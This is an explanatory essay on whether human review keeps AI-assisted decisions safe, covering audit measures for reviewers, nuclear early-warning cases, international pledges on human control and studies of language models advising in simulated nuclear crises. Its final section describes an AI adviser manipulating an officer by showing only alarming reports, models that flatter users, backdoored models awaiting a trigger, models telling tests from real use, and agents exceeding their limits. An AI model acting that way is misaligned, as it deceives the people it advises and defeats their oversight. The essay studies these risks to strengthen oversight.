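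Reviewers also need to know that stopping an action will not harm their careers. Holding them accountable for accuracy can undermine this, because a reviewer who worries about being wrong may find it safer to agree with the machine. One solution is to judge reviewers on a large set of planted and confirmed cases and never punish an individual refusal made in good faith. A low score would lead to retraining, as it does for airport officers. Managers would also have to drop any target that a refusal makes harder to meet, such as the length-of-stay target that UnitedHealth's coordinators allegedly had. No trial appears to have tested whether promising not to punish refusals changes how often people stop a machine. Staff may not believe the promise until they have seen a colleague stop something expensive and suffer no consequences.

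Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight often needs several layers. In their radiology example, a radiologist corrects the software on individual patients, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the software's accuracy. The auditors can find patterns that a single case doesn't show. Where possible, they should work from different records than the first reviewers used, because a second team at Minab would have found no error by checking the same outdated database. They also need a manager who doesn't lose money or status when they find an error.

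### What an audit should measure

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe. Five measurements would help an institution find out whether its oversight does this. It could make the first three on old cases before it starts using the software, which would supply much of the evidence Green asks for. It could then repeat them after each major update.

| Measurement | How to obtain it | Sign of trouble |
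|---|---|---|
| Detection rate on known errors | Plant wrong recommendations and missed cases | Reviewers approve most of them |
| False refusals | Mix in recommendations that specialists have confirmed | Reviewers reject many of them |
| Time per case | Log each review and look at the shortest ones as well as the average | Many reviews are too short to open the file |
| Whether refusals took effect | Follow a sample of refusals to the final outcome | The action went ahead anyway |
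| Outcomes in cases the system did not flag | Examine a random sample | Serious cases turn up in it |

The first two measurements make the override rate much more informative. Planted errors give an estimate of *c*, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override, and confirmed recommendations give an estimate of *f*, the share of right ones that they override. Rearranging the earlier formula then gives the share of recommendations that are wrong:

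*w* = (override rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

Suppose reviewers override 3 per cent of 10,000 recommendations, catch 60 per cent of planted errors and reject 1 per cent of recommendations confirmed to be correct. Then the share of recommendations that were wrong, *w*, is about 3.4 per cent, or roughly 340, and reviewers missed about 136 of them.

That estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If reviewers catch only 30 per cent of real errors, about 690 recommendations were wrong and reviewers missed about 480 of them. The override rate is 3 per cent in both cases. An institution whose planted errors are too easy to spot could underestimate its missed errors by a factor of more than three.

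Average review time can similarly mislead, because a reviewer who spends 20 minutes on half of her cases and five seconds on the rest averages about ten minutes. The audit should also compare detection rates early and late in a shift, since the Claude Code testers refused far fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests than at the start.

To check whether a refusal took effect, an auditor has to follow what happened to the case afterward. If a physician refuses to end a patient's nursing care, the auditor should find out whether the insurer kept paying, whether a colleague later approved the same denial, and how long any correction took. If a refusal is supposed to stop a machine, someone should also test it by refusing a harmless action, because the machine may be able to act through another route that no enforcement point covers.

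The last measurement takes the most work because most unflagged cases are fine. The fire inspectorate with the raised threshold had 1,960 buildings below it. If inspectors visited 100 of these at random and found no chained exits, nearly 60 of the buildings could still have them, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that upper limit below 20 would take about 300 such visits, or three months' work at the inspectors' pace before the contractor shortened their list.

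## Does keeping a person in command reduce the risk of catastrophe?

Catastrophic decisions are too rare for anyone to measure how often people get them right. A nuclear command has never had a real missile attack to detect, so it cannot check what its software misses the way a fire inspectorate can by visiting 300 low-scoring buildings. Catastrophic decisions also leave little time to think, and a mistake may be impossible to reverse or learn from.

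Drills give less assurance than one might expect. Suppose officers reject all 59 false alarms in a series of drills. At 95 per cent confidence, their failure rate could still be as high as 5 per cent. That rate would be very good for reviewers checking for errors in a pension office, but if the officers received one false alarm a year outside drills, they would have an 87 per cent chance of failing at least once in 40 years.

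### Thirty minutes to decide

A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. Some planners hope AI can give leaders more time by interpreting sensor data faster and more accurately. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) doubt this because somebody has to verify the result. A system that tests well can still make rare mistakes, including ones no person would make, and its reasoning may be hard to inspect.

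Whether AI saves time depends on how long it takes to check its answer. Suppose staff need eight minutes to assess the raw data and software needs one. The leader gains two minutes if checking the software's answer takes five, but loses two if it takes nine. Skipping the check would save seven minutes, but the decision would then rest on the software alone.

Even when warning software is highly accurate, whether an alarm is believable depends on how likely an attack already was. Suppose the software detects every real attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. On a quiet day, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, an alarm is about 100 times more likely to be false than real. In a crisis, when the chance is one in 100, the same alarm is about 100 times more likely to be real than false. The officer's decision therefore depends heavily on how well he or she reads world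 politics, and no record exists of how good such readings are.

### Petrov and the *Vincennes*

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet early-warning system. As the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* recounts, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Oko now indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov judged this a false alarm and told his superiors so.

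According to Physics Today, his main reason was that an American attack would have involved a barrage of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

Petrov was right, but his main reason, that a real attack would involve more missiles, would not have caught every false alarm. If the system had falsely indicated 500 missiles, the same reasoning would have pointed to a real attack. He also would not have made the launch decision. His role was closer to that of an adviser, and his doubt mattered because it changed what he told his superiors.

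It is disputed whether Petrov prevented a war. Podvig, writing on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), points out that the popular story assumes the Soviet Union would have launched as soon as it detected an attack. He argues that the Soviet Union had built its forces mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate, though the full history is complicated. If so, a mistaken report from Petrov might not have led to a launch.

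The crew of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, also disbelieved their equipment, but according to Kahn and colleagues, the equipment was right.

The two cases are often used to argue for opposite views of human judgement, but they also differ in that Petrov's doubt favoured waiting, while the crew's led them to fire. A veto can only prevent an action, and the crew could fire without the machine's agreement, so they were not exercising a veto. A rule requiring both the person and the machine to identify an attack before anyone could fire might have stopped them.

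Requiring a person and a machine to agree that an attack is under way before responding reduces false alarms but increases the chance of missing a real attack. Suppose each mistakes one harmless situation in 100 for an attack and misses 10 per cent of real attacks. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly see an attack in only one of 10,000 harmless situations, but at least one of them will fail to detect the attack in 19 per cent of real cases. A captain who expects a missile within seconds might reject that tradeoff, but a state whose submarines could retaliate later has much less reason to.

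An officer who sees only the software's display will tend to share its mistakes, so the officer's errors may not be independent of the software's. Petrov, by contrast, had his own ideas about how a war would start. Neither case shows how often people in his position would be right.

### What the nuclear pledges cover

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House (2024). At a White House press briefing, national security adviser Jake Sullivan said the two countries had never made this statement before. Dawn reported that China's official summary contained a similar statement.

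The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) calls for human control over the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications. It passed by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS, a research institute in Singapore.

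Seven of the nine have said in some form that humans will control nuclear use, so these votes do not mean that the group wants machines to launch missiles. But the nine have not accepted the wider demand. Talks in Geneva in June 2026 also ended without agreement on measures for military AI, and Russia firmly opposed binding ones, according to the Arms Control Association (2026).

In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After they met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that President Trump and Xi had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military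 SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Involvement is also a weaker requirement than control, because a person who clicks "approve" without reading is still involved.

On 4 December, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026) reports that they warned about AI in early warning and that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

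| Statement | What humans should control |
|---|---|
| United States and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| France and Britain | Actions critical to "informing and executing" the decision |
| UN General Assembly, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, as Bessent described it | The launch of any major military operation, through human involvement |

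The 2024 pledge covers only the final decision. Amoroso and colleagues note that nuclear-armed states have not ruled out using AI to identify launches, detect preparations for an attack or select responses. Suppose software classifies a flash as a launch, a language model summarises the intelligence and another program ranks three responses. A president who picks the second response has kept the pledge, but with only minutes to investigate, she is in the position of Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior. The French and British wording is better on this point because it covers the actions that inform the decision.

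### What language models advised in simulated crises

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested the advice that language models give on nuclear decisions. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis or war. In those 76, eight models had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and asked every question five times with the options in random order.

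Depending on the model, between 8 and 23 per cent of the answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Nearly all of these were threats, and recommendations of nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers. The average share of answers recommending either was 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect the countries' real doctrines.

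The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. A leader who asked only once would not know that the next run might contradict the first. Asking five times would reveal the disagreement with little effort. But consistent advice is not necessarily cautious. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often.

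Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers or human comparison group, so they cannot say whether the models were more aggressive than officials would be. The multiple-choice format included no options to request more information or signal the other side privately. Newer models may behave differently. Most importantly for human command, nobody in the experiment received the advice and decided whether to follow it.

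Time pressure may affect models as well as people. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. One of them, GPT-5.2, reached tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not be the only cause. If it is the main cause, a model's advice could become more dangerous just as its human reviewer runs out of time to check it.

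### Losing the means to refuse

Human command can also weaken without any crisis. Imagine a defence ministry with 60 analysts who assess threats independently of its AI platform. The platform performs well, so the ministry cuts 15 per cent of the remaining posts each year and stops buying its own satellite images. Each cut may look reasonable, but after ten years only about 12 analysts remain. The minister still has all her legal powers, yet when she doubts a warning, she has almost nobody to ask and no separate images to check it against.

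*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a longer version of this path, in which people hand over important decisions, lose meaningful influence and finally lose any realistic way to recover it. The paper stresses that handing over decisions does not by itself establish that outcome, because people may still have effective rights to decide, alternatives to the system and institutions that can change the arrangement.

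The Pentagon's cuts to its civilian-harm teams and the Polish colonoscopy study are some evidence for the early steps, but the Norwegian study found no clear loss of skill. None of this shows that an institution has permanently lost the ability to manage without AI, and ministries can hire analysts again.

But training an analyst takes years, and a rival may act sooner. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it act faster than its adversaries. Liao also warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. A ministry could test its independence from the platform by switching it off for a week each year in peacetime and having staff do the work. If that would be too dangerous, the minister's right to refuse has already lost much of its value.

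### The case for slower decisions

People who favour human approval reasonably argue that it can reduce risk even when the reviewers are bad at spotting errors, because it takes time. In Petrov's case, ground radar would have detected real missiles within minutes, so a rule to wait for the radar could have exposed the false alarm even if he had believed the satellites. A slower process also keeps people practised in the work, so they can take over if the software fails.

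This argument is persuasive for nuclear use, where a mistaken launch cannot be undone, but it depends on a state being able to wait without losing its weapons. If Podvig is right about the Soviet forces, part of the safety in 1983 came from weapons that did not have to be launched at once. A state that expects to lose its missiles in the first strike would find the same delay frightening, whoever was in command.

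Delay also helps only if it brings new information. Reviewers had a day or two to look again at the target in Minab, but its old label was still wrong afterward. Waiting can also cause a disaster. If malicious software is spreading through a power grid, an engineer who must approve every disconnection may approve them too late. Automatic disconnection makes sense in that case because engineers can reconnect a line later. The case for making a machine wait is much stronger when nobody can reverse what it does.

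### An adviser with aims of its own

The errors so far have been accidents. An AI adviser that favoured a particular outcome could cause a different problem, even if it were not permitted to act.

Suppose an officer thinks an attack is as likely as not. Eight equally informative reports exist, four suggesting an attack and four suggesting the opposite. Each should double or halve the odds, so all eight together should leave her estimate unchanged. If an AI adviser shows her only the four alarming reports, and she takes them for a fair sample, she will put the odds of an attack at 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 per cent. She could check all four and find them accurate. Requiring her approval for a response would not help, because she would now want to give it.

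An AI adviser might also learn which arguments persuade the person in command, or raise a matter when she is tired. Whether AI systems will have aims that lead them to do this is a separate question. Sienicki and Sienicki summarise Carlsmith's (2022) argument that a highly capable system that plans might benefit from gaining more control over its surroundings if its objectives conflict with people's interests. Such a system need not be hostile or conscious. The argument doesn't show that every capable system will seek power.

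Researchers have observed some AI behaviour that could contribute to a catastrophe. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list failures seen in experiments, including models that tell users what they want to hear and models that behave normally until a hidden trigger appears. In Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low, but often escalated further than announced once the crisis turned nuclear. It was bluffing an opponent, which the game allowed, rather than deceiving people it was advising. The agents METR investigated had acted outside their limits, but they were not advising a government.

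None of this shows an AI adviser steering an institution towards a lasting aim of its own. Testing for such an aim would be difficult. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so an adviser could give balanced advice in the test and selective advice afterwards. Planting errors to test the reviewer would not be enough either, since a reviewer who catches false statements may still be misled by a selection of true ones.

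The officer would have a better chance if she could read a random sample of the reports the adviser left out. In the example, they would all point away from an attack. But somebody has to collect those reports independently and know how to read them, and the ministry that cut its analysts from 60 to 12 may no longer have anyone free to do it.
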